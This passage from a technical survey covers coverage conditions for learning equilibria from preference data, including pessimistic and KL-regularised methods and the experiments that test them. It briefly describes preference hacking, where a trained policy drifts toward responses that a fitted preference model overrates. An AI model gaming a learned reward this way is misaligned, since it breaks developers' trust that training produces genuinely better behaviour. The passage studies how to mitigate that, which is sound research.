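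The online algorithm of Ye and colleagues avoids this problem by collecting data in rounds. Each round fits a preference function, computes its equilibrium policy, finds the opponent against which that policy's win rate is most uncertain, and collects new comparisons between the two. The equilibrium policy is the current best guess at the winner, so each batch goes to the row that seems to matter most. Their Theorem 2 guarantees that at least one round produces a policy with a loss of at most ε, and it contains no coverage coefficient. The number of rounds depends on how often candidate preference functions can still disagree about new comparisons after agreeing on all the earlier ones. But the method needs people to label new responses in every round, which an offline learner cannot request.

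New labels do not always remove the need for coverage. The method of Gao and colleagues samples from the current policy and from a base distribution μ in each of T rounds, and queries preferences between the responses. Averaging the policies from all rounds gives a duality gap of at most the order of

√(1/T) + √(C_μ e),

where e is the error of the regression in each round. The regression is accurate on average over responses from the current policy and from μ, and C_μ converts this into accuracy for an arbitrary opponent. For an ordinary reward, their corresponding theorem needs coverage only of the policy they compare against. They conjecture that the stronger condition is the price of general preferences, and leave open exactly what coverage is necessary. For purely offline data, the impossibility proofs described earlier show that covering the winner alone is too little.

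### Many players with separate rewards

The remaining results return to Markov games in which the learner sees rewards only through preferences between trajectories. Because the preference labels follow the Bradley–Terry model and rewards are linear in known features, the learner can estimate rewards by logistic regression. The version space is then a region around the estimated reward parameters.

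In their paper on preference-based multi-agent learning, Zhang and colleagues prove an upper bound that complements their impossibility theorem. The bound depends on how uncertain the rewards and transitions remain given the data, both under the equilibrium and when any one player deviates from it. In a linear model, this uncertainty shrinks as 1/√n once the data cover all the relevant directions of feature space. Unilateral coverage of both transitions and rewards is therefore enough here too.

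In their 2026 paper on human feedback, Nika and colleagues extend the result to data in which an adversary can replace a share η of the records, including trajectories and labels. The learner fits each player's rewards with a trimmed form of maximum likelihood designed to tolerate corrupted records. Then, like Cui and Du's algorithm for many players, it outputs the joint policy with the smallest estimated total gain from deviating.

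They consider two coverage conditions:

- *Uniform coverage.* The data vary in every direction of feature space, by at least ξ_P for individual steps and at least ξ_R times the number of steps for differences between trajectories.
- *Unilateral coverage.* In every direction, the data vary at least C_P times as much as the steps of any unilateral deviation do. They also vary at least C_R times as much as the differences between a deviation's trajectories and those of the behaviour policies.

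C_P and C_R work the opposite way to C_uni. Larger values mean better coverage, and the error grows with 1/√C_P and 1/√C_R.

For m players, H steps, d features and n records, the bounds on the total gain from deviating are as follows, leaving out the coverage constants and logarithms:

| Coverage | Error from corrupted records | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Hmη^(1−o(1)) | H²m√(poly(d)/n) |
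| Unilateral | H^(5/2)md^(3/4)√η | H²m√(poly(d)/n) |

Here poly(d) is a polynomial in d, and the exponent 1 − o(1) is slightly below one. More data removes the error from limited data but not the error from corruption. Halving the error from corruption requires cutting the corrupted share by about half under uniform coverage and by three quarters under unilateral coverage.

The bound for uniform coverage is weaker than it looks in the table. In the full theorem, part of the corruption term is multiplied by exp(H), which is about 22,000 for a game with ten steps, so the bound is informative only if the corrupted share of the data is very small. Huang and colleagues' guarantee for scalar rewards has a similar exponential factor, probably for the same reason. When one trajectory is far better than another, almost every label favours it, so the labels contain little information about how much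 better it is.

It remains open whether the √η under unilateral coverage is unavoidable. Nika and colleagues point out that the known lower bounds are linear in η and apply under uniform coverage. The same square root appears in the best results for a single agent and for two-player zero-sum games without uniform coverage, so it does not seem to come from having many players.

Under unilateral coverage, the learner must also guard against every reward function in a confidence set. It cannot compute the worst one directly because the gradient needed to find it depends on the unknown equilibrium. Nika and colleagues instead estimate this gradient from the trajectories of the two behaviour policies and take T₁ steps along the estimate. This substitution requires the data to cover the equilibrium and unilateral deviations from it, and it adds a term that shrinks as 1/√T₁.

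Nika and colleagues' third algorithm targets a coarse correlated equilibrium, which avoids searching through every joint policy. In such an equilibrium the players may coordinate their random choices, and no player gains by committing in advance to a different policy. The algorithm treats each step as a separate game and lets the players adjust their policies over T₂ rounds. It keeps the bound for unilateral coverage, plus a term of order Hm²/T₂, and runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is a little slower than polynomial. A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker target than a Nash equilibrium in general games, but in a one-step, two-player zero-sum game, the players' separate policies in a coarse correlated equilibrium form a Nash equilibrium.

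## Theorems that relax the condition or change the target

The impossibility proofs rule out any guarantee that holds for every game when the data may lack one deviation. They do not rule out guarantees that depend on a game's payoffs or that target something easier than an equilibrium of the original game.

### Bounds that adapt to the game

Unilateral coverage requires data good enough to estimate the payoff of every deviation accurately, but a rough estimate is often enough to show that a deviation would not improve a player's payoff. In *Offline Learning in Markov Games with General Function Approximation*, Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem based on this observation.

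Like Cui and Du's algorithm for games with many players, theirs compares an upper estimate U of what a player could earn by deviating with a lower estimate L of what the player earns by staying. But it takes the larger of the two players' estimated gains, not their sum, as the estimated gap of a candidate pair π, and outputs the pair with the smallest one. (Here "gap" means the larger of the two players' possible gains, so the duality gap is at most twice as large.)

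For any pair of policies, let w = U − L be the distance between the two estimates of a player's payoff, and let d be any deviation from π by one player. Let s(d) be the highest upper estimate of any deviation by that player, minus U(d). With high probability, and if the candidate payoff functions include the true one,

gap of the output ≤ gap of π + w(π) + w(d) + s(d),

where each player uses the d that makes the bound smallest, and the larger of the two bounds applies. To see why, note that the player's estimated gain is U(d) + s(d) − L(π). U(d) is above the true payoff of d by at most w(d), and L(π) is below the true payoff of π by at most w(π). The true payoff of d is above that of π by at most the gap of π.

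Unilateral coverage makes w(d) small for every deviation from the equilibrium, but the theorem requires only one d per player for which w(d) + s(d) is small. If d is the deviation with the highest upper estimate, s(d) is zero and only the data on d and on the equilibrium matter. If the data on that deviation are poor, another choice of d may give a better bound. Suppose the equilibrium payoff lies between 0.49 and 0.51, the payoff of one deviation lies between 0.1 and 0.6, and all other deviations have upper estimates below 0.51. Taking the uncertain deviation as d gives a bound of 0.02 + 0.5 = 0.52. Taking the equilibrium as d, which the theorem allows, gives 0.02 + 0.02 + 0.09 = 0.13.

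Zhang and colleagues illustrate the saving with a three-by-three game. Each cell below shows the payoff and, in brackets, the cell's share of the data:

| | b1 | b2 | b3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **a1** | 0.5 (p₁) | 0.75 (p₂) | 0.75 (p₂) |
| **a2** | 0.25 (p₂) | 0 (p₃) | 0 (p₃) |
| **a3** | 0.25 (p₂) | 0 (p₃) | 0 (p₃) |

The equilibrium is (a1, b1), although the paper has the row player minimise and this cell is an equilibrium only if the row player maximises. The data often contain the equilibrium but rarely the other cells in its row and column, so p₂ is much smaller than p₁.

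The largest density ratio is 1/p₂, so the bound from unilateral coverage requires on the order of 1/(p₂ε²) records. But every deviation lowers the deviating player's payoff by 0.25, so about 1/p₂ records, up to constants and logarithms, are enough to show that no deviation helps. With that many records, the equilibrium cell has the highest upper estimate, and only the data on that cell affect the bound. The requirement falls to the larger of 1/p₂ and 1/(p₁ε²). With p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.001 and ε = 0.01, that is 20,000 records instead of 10 million.

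Much of this improvement comes from the analysis. Suppose the margin of error is 0.01 at (a1, b1) and 0.2 on the rest of the cross. Cui and Du's paired confidence bounds then give a lower matrix with value 0.49 and an upper matrix with value 0.51, so they also certify a gap of 0.02. Zhang and colleagues show that their framework includes algorithms designed for two-player zero-sum games and that the adaptive guarantee extends to these algorithms.

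The same reasoning applies to a preference game with a Condorcet winner. Once the lower estimate of the winner's win rate against some response is above 50%, no further comparisons with that response are needed. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 15 comparisons are enough at 99% confidence if the winner has won 90% of them, but about 23,000 are needed if it has won 51%. A dataset can therefore include just a few comparisons between the winner and each response that loses badly to it.

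It cannot omit them, though. In the first of Cui and Du's two games, where (a2, b1) is missing from the data, the bound is at least 0.75 when π is the equilibrium. The best choice of π is (a1, b2), because the data contain all the deviations from it. With enough data, the algorithm outputs this pair, as the paired confidence bounds do, and the duality gap is again 0.5.

The theorem also covers correlated equilibria and games with many players. But the algorithm has to compute an estimated gap for every candidate policy, so the result is about which data are sufficient, not how to train a model.

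### Covered best responses

If some well-sampled opponent always does nearly as well against the learner as the best response does, the learner can ignore the other opponents. Huang and colleagues base their positive result for general preferences on this idea. They also proved that covering the minimax winner is not enough.

They assume that the reference policy generated both responses in every record. They measure how far a policy is from the reference policy by the χ²-divergence, which in their version is half of the average density ratio minus one. A policy that always gives a response of reference probability 5%, for example, has a density ratio of 20 and a divergence of 9.5. For a policy π and a limit C, they define

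subopt(π, C) = (the highest score of any policy against π) − (the highest score against π of any policy with divergence at most C).

It is zero if some best response to π is within the limit.

Their Theorem 7.2 bounds the duality gap of the learned policy π̂ by the order of

subopt(π̂, C) + C × (a statistical error that shrinks as the data grow),

for whichever C makes the sum smallest. The algorithm, Iterative χPO, first fits a preference function to the data. It then improves the policy over many rounds, using the average score against the current policy as the reward and a χ² penalty to keep the policy near the reference.

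A larger C reduces the error from excluding rare responses but multiplies the statistical error. Suppose the best response to π̂ scores 0.3 but has reference probability 0.1%, while a response with probability 5% scores 0.2. Let the statistical error be 0.002. Allowing only the common response gives C = 9.5 and a bound of about 0.1 + 0.019 = 0.119, up to constants. Allowing the rare one gives C = 499.5 and a bound of about 1. The larger C gives a smaller bound only when the statistical error is below about 0.0002.

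Nobody knows π̂ before training, so a guarantee in advance requires every policy to have a nearly best response close to the reference policy. Here, this requirement is never more demanding than unilateral coverage, even though unilateral coverage concerns only comparisons with the winner. As noted earlier, when one policy generates both responses, a finite unilateral coefficient means that this policy gives every response some probability. No policy's density ratio then exceeds the coefficient, so subopt is zero once C reaches about half the coefficient.

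This condition can be much less demanding than unilateral coverage. One example is a game with 1,000 responses, three of which form a rock-paper-scissors cycle. The reference policy gives each of these three a probability of 10% and splits the remaining 70% among the other 997. Each of the 997 does worse against every opponent than one particular response in the cycle. Every policy therefore has a best response in the cycle, and C = 4.5 makes subopt zero for every policy. The unilateral coefficient, calculated from density ratios, is about 4,700 because the data must also cover comparisons with each of the 997 weaker responses.

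If the reference policy never gave the 997 weak responses, the unilateral coefficient would be infinite, but subopt would still be zero. The impossibility proofs still hold, because the same data also fit a game in which one of the missing responses beats everything. In that game, subopt is large for any policy the learner could sensibly choose, and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The same happens in the games behind Theorem 7.1, where the data contain only a and b. In the first game, the unseen response d always beats b, while a and b can only tie with b, so subopt(b, C) is 1 however large C is.

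The condition is thus an assumption about responses that the data may not contain, and the data cannot confirm it. It seems plausible when a strong model generated the data and most unseen responses are gibberish, but less plausible when the aim of training is to find responses better than any the model usually gives.

### Restricted opponents

Another option is to stop asking for protection against responses that the data do not cover. *Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* motivates this with a game with three responses and no penalty. The data show beyond doubt that y1 always beats y2 but contain no comparison with y3.

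A pessimistic learner like that of Ye and colleagues maximises its worst-case win rate. Let u₁, u₂ and u₃ be the probabilities of the three responses under the learner's policy. Its worst-case win rates are:

| Opponent | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| always y1 | u₁/2, since y3 may always lose to y1 |
| always y2 | u₁ + u₂/2, since y3 may always lose to y2 |
| always y3 | u₃/2, since y1 and y2 may always lose to y3 |

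Mixed opponents do no better than these. The smallest of the three rates reaches its maximum of 1/4 when u₁ = u₃ = 1/2. So half the time the learner gives a response it knows nothing about, and it can guarantee a win rate of only 25%.

With scalar rewards, a pessimistic learner avoids unseen responses. In a preference game, the opponent can also play the unseen response y3, so the learner must assume that every other response loses to y3 and can protect itself only by playing y3 too.

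The hedge is the best possible if the aim is to do as well as possible in the worst case, as the worst-case win rates in the two extreme cases show:

| Learner's policy | y3 always loses | y3 always wins |
|---|---|---|
| always y1 | 50% | 0% |
| y1 and y3, half each | 25% | 25% |

But the guaranteed win rate falls as the number of unseen responses grows. With k unseen responses, the same calculation gives y1 and each unseen response a probability of 1/(k + 1). With 99, the learner plays y1, the one response known to be good, 1% of the time, and its guaranteed win rate is 0.5%. Language models have far more than 99 unseen responses, though in practice a penalty for leaving the reference policy would limit the effect.

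The paper restricts the opponent to a set of covered policies, defined relative to the policy that generated the data. When any two policies in the set play each other, the mean squared disagreement between any two plausible preference functions must be at most C times their mean squared disagreement on the data. The set includes every policy whose density ratio is at most √C. If preferences are linear in known features, a policy can also qualify because its features resemble those in the data.

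The learner then picks the policy with the best worst-case win rate against covered opponents. In the example, excluding y3 as an opponent removes the last row of the first table. The smaller of the remaining two rates is highest when u₁ = 1, so the learner always plays y1. It may still play y3, but this wouldn't help because the pessimistic estimates have y3 losing to both y1 and y2.

Lemma 3.2 states that the resulting policy π̂ satisfies

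P\*(π̂, π) ≥ 1/2 − 2√(Cε)

for every covered policy π. Here P\* is the true win rate, C is at least 1, and ε bounds the average absolute disagreement between plausible preference functions on the data. If C is 25 and ε is 0.0001, the policy wins at least 40% of the time against every covered opponent.

The reason is easiest to see when the covered set contains exactly the policies with density ratio at most √C. If both players must choose from this set, the game has an equilibrium policy that wins at least half the time against every covered opponent. On pairs of covered policies, a plausible preference function differs from the truth by at most √(Cε) on average, so the pessimistic estimate of this policy's worst-case win rate is at least 1/2 − √(Cε). The learner picks the policy with the highest such estimate, and that policy's true worst-case win rate is no lower than its estimate.

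The lemma guarantees nothing against uncovered opponents. If y3 always beats y1, the restricted policy always loses to y3, whereas the hedge would have won a quarter of the time. The lemma is therefore compatible with the impossibility proofs, which concern the duality gap against all opponents. In the games behind Theorem 7.1, the covered responses a and b tie, so the restricted learner may play either. It then meets the lemma's guarantee exactly but may still lose to d every time.

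Restricting opponents and assuming covered best responses are closely related. An uncovered opponent can beat the restricted policy by a larger margin than the best covered opponent does, and subopt(π̂, C) measures the difference. If the difference is zero and the covered set C is defined by the same divergence limit as the restriction, the restricted guarantee extends to all opponents. Huang and colleagues therefore assume that uncovered responses do no better than covered ones, while the restricted equilibrium excludes uncovered responses from the target.

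### Games with a KL penalty

A penalty for leaving the reference policy restricts opponents more gradually. In the penalised game from the previous section, each player pays for its KL divergence from the reference policy. Recent papers write the weight of this penalty as 1/η, so a larger η means a weaker penalty. If q(a) is the average win rate of response a against a fixed opponent, the best response in the penalised game is

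π(a) = ref(a) exp(ηq(a)) / (the sum of ref(b) exp(ηq(b)) over all responses b),

where ref is the reference policy. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, the exponential in the numerator is at most e^η, and the denominator is at least 1. The density ratio of a best response to the reference policy is therefore at most e^η. For scores between −1 and 1, which span twice the range, the limit is e^(2η).

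If the reference policy generated the data, every policy in the penalised game thus has a covered best response, though the constant may be enormous. The penalty also limits the harm from a missing response. Suppose an opponent wins half the time with every known response and always wins with an unseen one that has reference probability r. Its best response then gains (1/η) log(1 − r + r e^(η/2)) over a win rate of one half, after paying the penalty. For r = 0.001:

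| η | Limit on the density ratio, e^η | Gain from the unseen response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.0006 |
| 5 | 148 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.014 |
| 20 | 485 million | 0.16 |

As η grows, the gain approaches 1/2, the value in the game without a penalty. The impossibility proofs describe this limit.

#### Faster rates under unilateral coverage

In *Beyond Pessimism*, Zhang and colleagues use the penalty to do without pessimism. Their algorithm fits a payoff function by least squares and outputs the equilibrium of the estimated penalised game. With N candidate payoff functions, they prove that the duality gap of the penalised game is at most of order

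(η + η³) C_uni log(N/δ)/n.

Halving the gap takes twice as much data, whereas Ye and colleagues' pessimistic method needs four times as much. The difference arises because a small error in the estimated payoffs shifts the penalised best response only slightly, and a slight shift away from an optimum worsens the objective by an amount proportional to the square of the shift.

The proof still needs unilateral coverage, but not separate coverage of the learned policy. The distance between the learned and true equilibria depends on the payoff errors when the learned policies play each other. Zhang and colleagues split these errors into a part that involves the true equilibrium policies and a part that involves only the difference between the learned and true policies. The second part cancels because one player's overestimate is the other's underestimate. The remaining errors all involve one player's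 equilibrium policy, so data on unilateral deviations control them.

The penalty does not shrink the set of pairs that the data must cover. The penalised equilibrium gives some probability to every response that the reference policy can produce, so its cross includes every pair of such responses, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three coverage conditions differ only in how much data they require on each pair. Restrictions on the candidate payoff functions can still let data on some pairs substitute for data on others. The bound has no explicit exponential constant, but an exponential factor can still enter through C_uni, which depends on the density ratio of the unknown equilibrium. That ratio may be as large as e^(2η).

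*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) reports a similar result under what it calls single-policy coverage. For general preferences with a KL penalty, its algorithm needs on the order of 1/ε samples and no confidence bounds. Its main insight is that the penalty bounds the density ratio between every candidate optimal policy and the reference policy. The ratio between any two such policies is therefore also bounded (by e^(2η) for win rates), so data that cover one cover them all, up to a constant.

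This is consistent with Theorem 7.1, in which single-policy coverage fails, because the policy to be covered is different. If the reference policy, like the data, gives only a and b, the penalised game excludes c and d. If it gives all four, the penalised equilibrium also uses all four, so the data do not cover it. In both cases, the proof of Theorem 7.1 does not apply to the penalised game.

#### Coverage anchored at the reference policy

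Unilateral coverage is defined relative to an equilibrium that the learner does not know. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) avoids this by replacing the equilibrium with the reference policy. The data must cover every combination of policies in which all players but one follow the reference policy and the remaining player plays anything. Because the reference policy is known, the learner can estimate the coverage coefficient from the dataset.

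For m players whose rewards lie between 0 and 1, Chen and Zhang bound the total gain from deviating in the penalised game by the order of

mηC e^(ηm) log(N/δ)/n,

where C is the new coefficient. The exponential factor is the price of moving from the reference policy, which the data cover, to the learned policies. Each opponent contributes a density ratio of up to e^η. There are only m − 1 opponents, so the proof supports the smaller factor e^(η(m−1)). For two players and η = 10, that is 22,000 instead of 485 million. Their more tractable algorithm, which finds a coarse correlated equilibrium, relies on the same coverage condition but has the slower rate of 1/√n.

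Although this condition can be checked, it can still be strong. If the reference policy generates both responses independently, C equals the coefficient C_μ from the previous section, which is extremely large for long texts. The condition also requires data on every pair of responses that the reference policy can produce.

Cui and Du's two games show how this fits with the impossibility proofs. If the reference policies give every action some probability, the condition fails because the data lack (a2, b1). If they always play a1 and b2, the condition holds, because the data contain (a1, b2) and both deviations from it. But the penalty for any other action is then infinite, so (a1, b2) is the equilibrium of both penalised games. The learner finds this pair easily, but it has a duality gap of 0.5 in the original games.

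#### Several steps, and the original game

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization*, state a rate of 1/n for games with H steps. Their bound is of order

(ηH⁵ + η³H⁹) C_uni log(N/δ)/n

under unilateral coverage. However, the theorem has a side condition that simplifies to

η + log(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²),

where α is the smallest positive probability that the reference policy gives to any action. If the reference policy uses two or more actions in even one state, α is at most 1/2 and log(1/α) is at least 0.69, but the right-hand side is never more than 0.25. The condition can therefore hold only if the reference policy is deterministic, and then the penalty leaves the learner no choice. As stated, the theorem does not establish the faster rate for any game in which there is something to learn. The one-step result in *Beyond Pessimism*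 has no such condition.

The faster rates also apply only to the penalised game. If every response has reference probability at least e^(−K), the penalised equilibrium can have a duality gap of up to 2K/η in the original game. Bringing that below ε requires η to be at least of order K/ε. With η of that order, the bound from *Beyond Pessimism* requires on the order of K³C_uni/ε⁴ records, compared with 1/ε² for the pessimistic methods. These bounds therefore offer no saving in data to a developer who wants a policy that no other policy beats, though the penalised equilibrium may be the right target for one who wants to stay close to the reference policy anyway.

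## Experiments and measurements of coverage

A clean test of unilateral coverage would take a dataset and remove only the comparisons with deviations. The experiments described here either change several things at once or do not vary coverage. The quantities measured on language models are density ratios between policies, which can be far larger than the coefficient in the theorems.

### Datasets with and without deviations

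In their paper on preference-based multi-agent learning, Zhang and colleagues trained policies in four cooperative environments, using datasets that mix expert play with other play in different proportions. Two of these datasets come closest to a test of unilateral coverage. In Mix-Expert, experts produced three quarters of the data. Mix-Unilateral includes play in which one player departs from the expert policy, but experts produced only half of its data. They scored the learned policies by total reward, or return, and concluded that the experiments verify the theory.

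The two mixtures differ in more than their deviations, so a difference in return could have several causes. A policy trained on Mix-Unilateral might do better because the data cover deviations, or merely because the data are more varied. It might do worse because the mixture contains a third less expert data.

Varied data makes the reward easier to learn, a benefit unrelated to equilibria. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label comparing two equally good trajectories is equally likely to favour either one, so labels on expert play alone contain little information about what earns reward. If one trajectory earns two units more than the other, the label favours it 88% of the time. Adding poor play of any kind therefore helps, whether one player deviates or all of them do.

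Cooperative tasks are also an unlikely place to find the effect. If all players share one reward, a learner can treat the team as a single agent that chooses everyone's actions. When the team's return is within ε of the highest possible, no player can gain more than ε by deviating, because the deviation produces another team policy. A pessimistic single-agent learner needs data only on the best policy, so good coverage of expert play could be enough. The impossibility proofs use zero-sum games, where this argument fails.

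A policy with a low return can still be at or near equilibrium. Suppose two players each choose left or right, and both earn 1 if they both choose left, 0.5 if they both choose right, and 0 otherwise. If both choose right, neither can gain by switching alone, so this pair of choices is an equilibrium with half the best possible return.

Five responses are enough for a cleaner test. Let w always beat the other four, p, q, r and s, and let p, r and s always beat q. There are ten distinct pairs, and the first of three equally large datasets gives each pair a tenth of the records. The other two drop two pairs and double two others:

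| Dataset | Dropped | Doubled | Comparisons with w covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | none | none | 4 of 4 |
| Deviations kept | p–q, r–s | p–r, q–s | 4 of 4 |
| One deviation removed | w–q, r–s | w–r, q–s | 3 of 4 |

Each response appears in 40% of the records in all three datasets. The last two datasets are equally varied, but they differ in whether a missing pair involves the winner.

Given unlimited data from each dataset, a pessimistic learner that allows any skew-symmetric preference function always plays w on the first two and has zero duality gap. On the third, it cannot rule out that q always beats w, so it plays w two thirds of the time and a response known to beat q the rest of the time, which leaves a gap of 2/3. No method can guarantee a smaller gap from those data. Repeating the test with Bradley–Terry preferences would be a useful check. The learner could then infer how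 w fares against q from their results against p, so the gap should still approach zero with enough data after the deviation is removed.

### Pessimism in language-model training

*Mitigating Preference Hacking in Policy Optimization with Pessimism* tests pessimism on language models trained to summarise documents and to act as helpful assistants. Its main method, P3O, approximates the restricted equilibrium described in the previous section. While the policy trains, an adversary adjusts the preference function to make the policy's current responses look as bad as possible. A simpler variant, PRPO, applies pessimism to a scalar reward.

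The paper compares these methods with three others that do not use pessimism. REINFORCE trains the model to maximise a fitted reward, and DPO fits the policy directly to the comparisons under the Bradley–Terry model. Nash-EMA, from Munos and colleagues, plays the preference game using a fitted preference model. To evaluate a trained policy, the paper prompts another language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to choose between a response from that policy and one from the reference policy.

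On both tasks, P3O and PRPO quickly reached a higher quality and kept it as training continued. DPO and REINFORCE either deteriorated with further training or needed a KL penalty so strong that it limited their progress. Even with settings chosen for the best evaluation result, they did worse than the pessimistic methods. Nash-EMA levelled off at a lower win rate on summarisation. On the assistant task, its win rate was similar to the pessimistic methods', but its responses were much longer and more idiosyncratic.

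The deterioration is a sign of poor coverage. As training moves the policy away from the responses in the data, the fitted model becomes less reliable, and the policy shifts towards responses that the model overrates. Ye and colleagues proved that pessimism guards against this error.

These experiments support pessimism in general more than restricting the opponent. PRPO has no opponent to restrict, and it also held up under long training. None of the three baselines combines pessimism with an unrestricted opponent, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of the restriction. According to the paper, earlier work had not tested that combination empirically because the optimisation is so hard.

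The comparison varies the method but not whether the data contain deviations, so coverage stays the same throughout. The win rate over the reference policy also doesn't give an upper bound on the duality gap, because a policy can beat the reference policy 90% of the time and still lose every time to a third policy.

### Measured distances between policies

Ye and colleagues cite two figures on whether good coverage is realistic for language models. The first comes from Bai, Jones and colleagues' *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), where the average density ratio between the trained policy and the initial model exceeded e²⁵, or about 72 billion, during training.

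Ye and colleagues measured the second figure themselves. They considered using Gemma-7B-it to generate training data for the smaller Gemma-2B-it, and found an average KL divergence of 456.4 between the two models over 15,000 prompts. The exponential of a KL divergence is a lower bound on the average density ratio in the same direction, so this corresponds to a ratio of at least 10¹⁹⁸. They do not state the direction of the divergence. The direction matters because coverage of the smaller model by the larger one's data depends on how much more likely the smaller model's responses are under the smaller model than under the larger one.

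They conclude that the coverage coefficient "probably explodes in realistic scenarios" and that learning the optimal policy from existing data is unlikely. Both figures concern models from 2022 to 2024, so they are now mainly of historical interest. But they are large because a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which is also true of newer models. If two models' probabilities typically differ by a factor of three per token, the KL divergence over a 400-token response is about 440.

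If the coefficient C in their theorem were e²⁵, the bound would be useless, because the sample-size formula given earlier would require about 3 × 10¹⁵ comparisons with N/δ at one million and a target loss of 0.1.

C measures how much candidate preference functions differ on the winner's results relative to how much they differ on the data, so it can be far smaller than a density ratio.

Suppose that a response has 200 tokens, with two options for each. The data policy chooses between them at random, and the equilibrium policy of the penalised game chooses the first option 75% of the time. Suppose also that every candidate preference function depends only on the share of first options in each response, and that the win rate is linear in the difference between the two responses' shares. The candidates differ only in the slope, which can be positive or negative.

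In the data, the difference between two responses' shares has an average square of 0.0025. The winner's average share is 0.75, and the most distant opponent has a share of zero, so the squared difference is 0.5625. C is therefore 0.5625/0.0025 = 225. The same example gives very different numbers for the other quantities:

| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Exponential of the KL divergence from the data policy | e²⁶ |
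| Average density ratio of the winner | e⁴⁵ |
| Largest density ratio of the winner | e⁸¹ |
| C if preferences depend on the share of first options | 225 |
| C if the candidates include every preference function | about e¹⁸³ |

C is still 225 if the preference model has a separate weight for each of the 200 positions, because the data vary in every direction that matters. At this value, the formula requires about ten million comparisons for the same N/δ and target, which is a large dataset but not an absurd one. The value in the last row of the table is so large because an unrestricted preference function could take any value on a response that the data policy almost never produces.

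The preferences in this example follow a single ranking, but the coefficient can be small even when preferences contain cycles. In the earlier example with ten styles and a million responses, C was only 50 even though the styles could beat one another in any pattern.

Ye and colleagues measure density ratios but do not estimate the coefficient C that they define. Neither of their figures involves an equilibrium policy or its deviations, so the measurements do not show whether a realistic preference model could have a manageable coefficient.

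Ye and colleagues tested how well their preference models generalise using Reward-Bench, in which a model picks the better of two responses. Their training data contained little mathematics or code, so they regard the reasoning questions as out of distribution. On those questions, the preference model built on LLaMA3-8B was right 94.8% of the time, against 87.8% for a Bradley–Terry reward model trained from the same starting point on the same data. On the hard chat questions, the LLaMA3-8B preference model was right 65.2% of the time, and a smaller one built on Gemma-2B scored 40.5%, worse than guessing.

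A benchmark average of this kind measures accuracy on pairs fixed in advance, whereas C is a worst case over opponents and candidate functions. The deterioration of the non-pessimistic methods suggests that training can find these worst-case opponents, so high accuracy on ordinary pairs is only weak evidence that C is small.

### Collecting fresh comparisons

Developers usually respond to poor coverage by collecting new data during training instead of relying on a fixed dataset. In each round, they sample responses from the latest policy, obtain new preference labels and train again, so the data change with the policy. If a whole training run makes typical responses e²⁵ times as likely as they were at the start, and the change is spread evenly over ten rounds, each round raises their likelihood by a factor of only e^2.5, or about 12.

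Ye and colleagues compared the two approaches using Zephyr-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model. For the offline methods, they sampled two responses to each prompt and had a simulated labeller, the preference model built on LLaMA3-8B, choose between them. They then trained one policy with DPO and another with IPO, a related method that does not assume Bradley–Terry preferences. The online version repeated the cycle of sampling and training three times. The first column of results below uses the simulated labeller as judge. The second uses AlpacaEval 2, a separate benchmark in which GPT-4 Preview compares each policy's responses with its own.

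| Policy | Win rate against offline IPO | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.1% | 4.6% |
| Offline DPO | 41% | 9.3% |
| Offline IPO | 50% | 9.4% |
| Online | 78% | 17.7% |

Any opponent that beats a policy gives a lower bound on that policy's duality gap. The online policy beats offline IPO 78% of the time, which is a score of 0.56, so offline IPO has a gap of at least 1.12 in the game defined by the simulated labeller without a KL penalty. The largest possible gap is 2. Offline IPO beats the starting model 87.9% of the time, so offline training clearly improved the model, but the resulting policy is still far from equilibrium. The table gives no useful bound for the online policy, because none of the other policies beats it.

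Poor coverage may explain part of this gap, but the experiment does not isolate its effect. The online method also selected the best of four sampled responses, while the offline methods used two, and it retrained its preference model in every round. An offline method with as many labels and the same selection step might have done better than those in the table. The improvement also appeared on AlpacaEval, so it was not confined to the judge that supplied the training labels.

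The practical online method also explores much less than the algorithm in the theorem. The theoretical algorithm chooses its opponent using a measure of uncertainty that has no simple formula for neural networks, so Ye and colleagues use the best of four responses from the current policy as the opponent. This opponent is at most four times as likely as the current policy to give any particular response, because the response has to appear among the four samples. A strong response that the current policy almost never gives will probably be missing from the data.

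*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies INPO, a method that samples from its current policy in every round and updates the policy directly, without fitting a preference model. For a penalty of weight β, the paper constructs a game and proves that the duality gap very probably stays above a constant until the number of samples approaches the order of e^(1/(4β)). A learner that collects fresh data therefore still needs coverage of the opponents that would expose its weaknesses.

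The language-model experiments with INPO use a default penalty of β = 0.0025. At this value and 99% confidence, the theorem allows the method to fail for more than 10⁴⁰ samples. Despite this worst case, three rounds of INPO with 20,000 prompts each raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 34.8% to 53.7%.

Despite these gains, INPO may have missed some strong opponents. It sampled eight responses per prompt, or 480,000 over the three rounds. If the model used some excellent style once in a million responses throughout, that style had about a 38% chance of appearing in the data at all.

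Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, searches for opponents that the data cover poorly. In each round, it chooses a sampling policy on whose samples the current policy and some alternative could still disagree most, relative to their disagreement on the comparisons already collected. A second term keeps each update close to the previous policy. Their bound on the total error over T rounds grows roughly as √T and does not depend exponentially on 1/β.

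The guarantee requires many preference labels. Under the theorem's schedule, round t uses t²(t + 1) preference queries, so 100 rounds need about 26 million. Halving the average error takes about four times as many rounds and therefore about 256 times as many queries. Nan and colleagues leave reducing these batch sizes to future work.

The language model experiments use DENPO, an approximation that takes less computation. The table shows its AlpacaEval 2 win rates after three rounds, adjusted for response length and judged by GPT-4o-mini. Each figure is an average over three training runs, with its standard deviation. A larger step size lets the policy change more in each update, and the runs with the two largest step sizes also use a weaker KL penalty.

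| Step size | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 53.7 ± 0.4% | 52.0 ± 1.3% |
| Twice the default | 52.1 ± 2.6% | 52.6 ± 3.1% |
| Four times | 46.3 ± 2.9% | 57.6 ± 2.9% |
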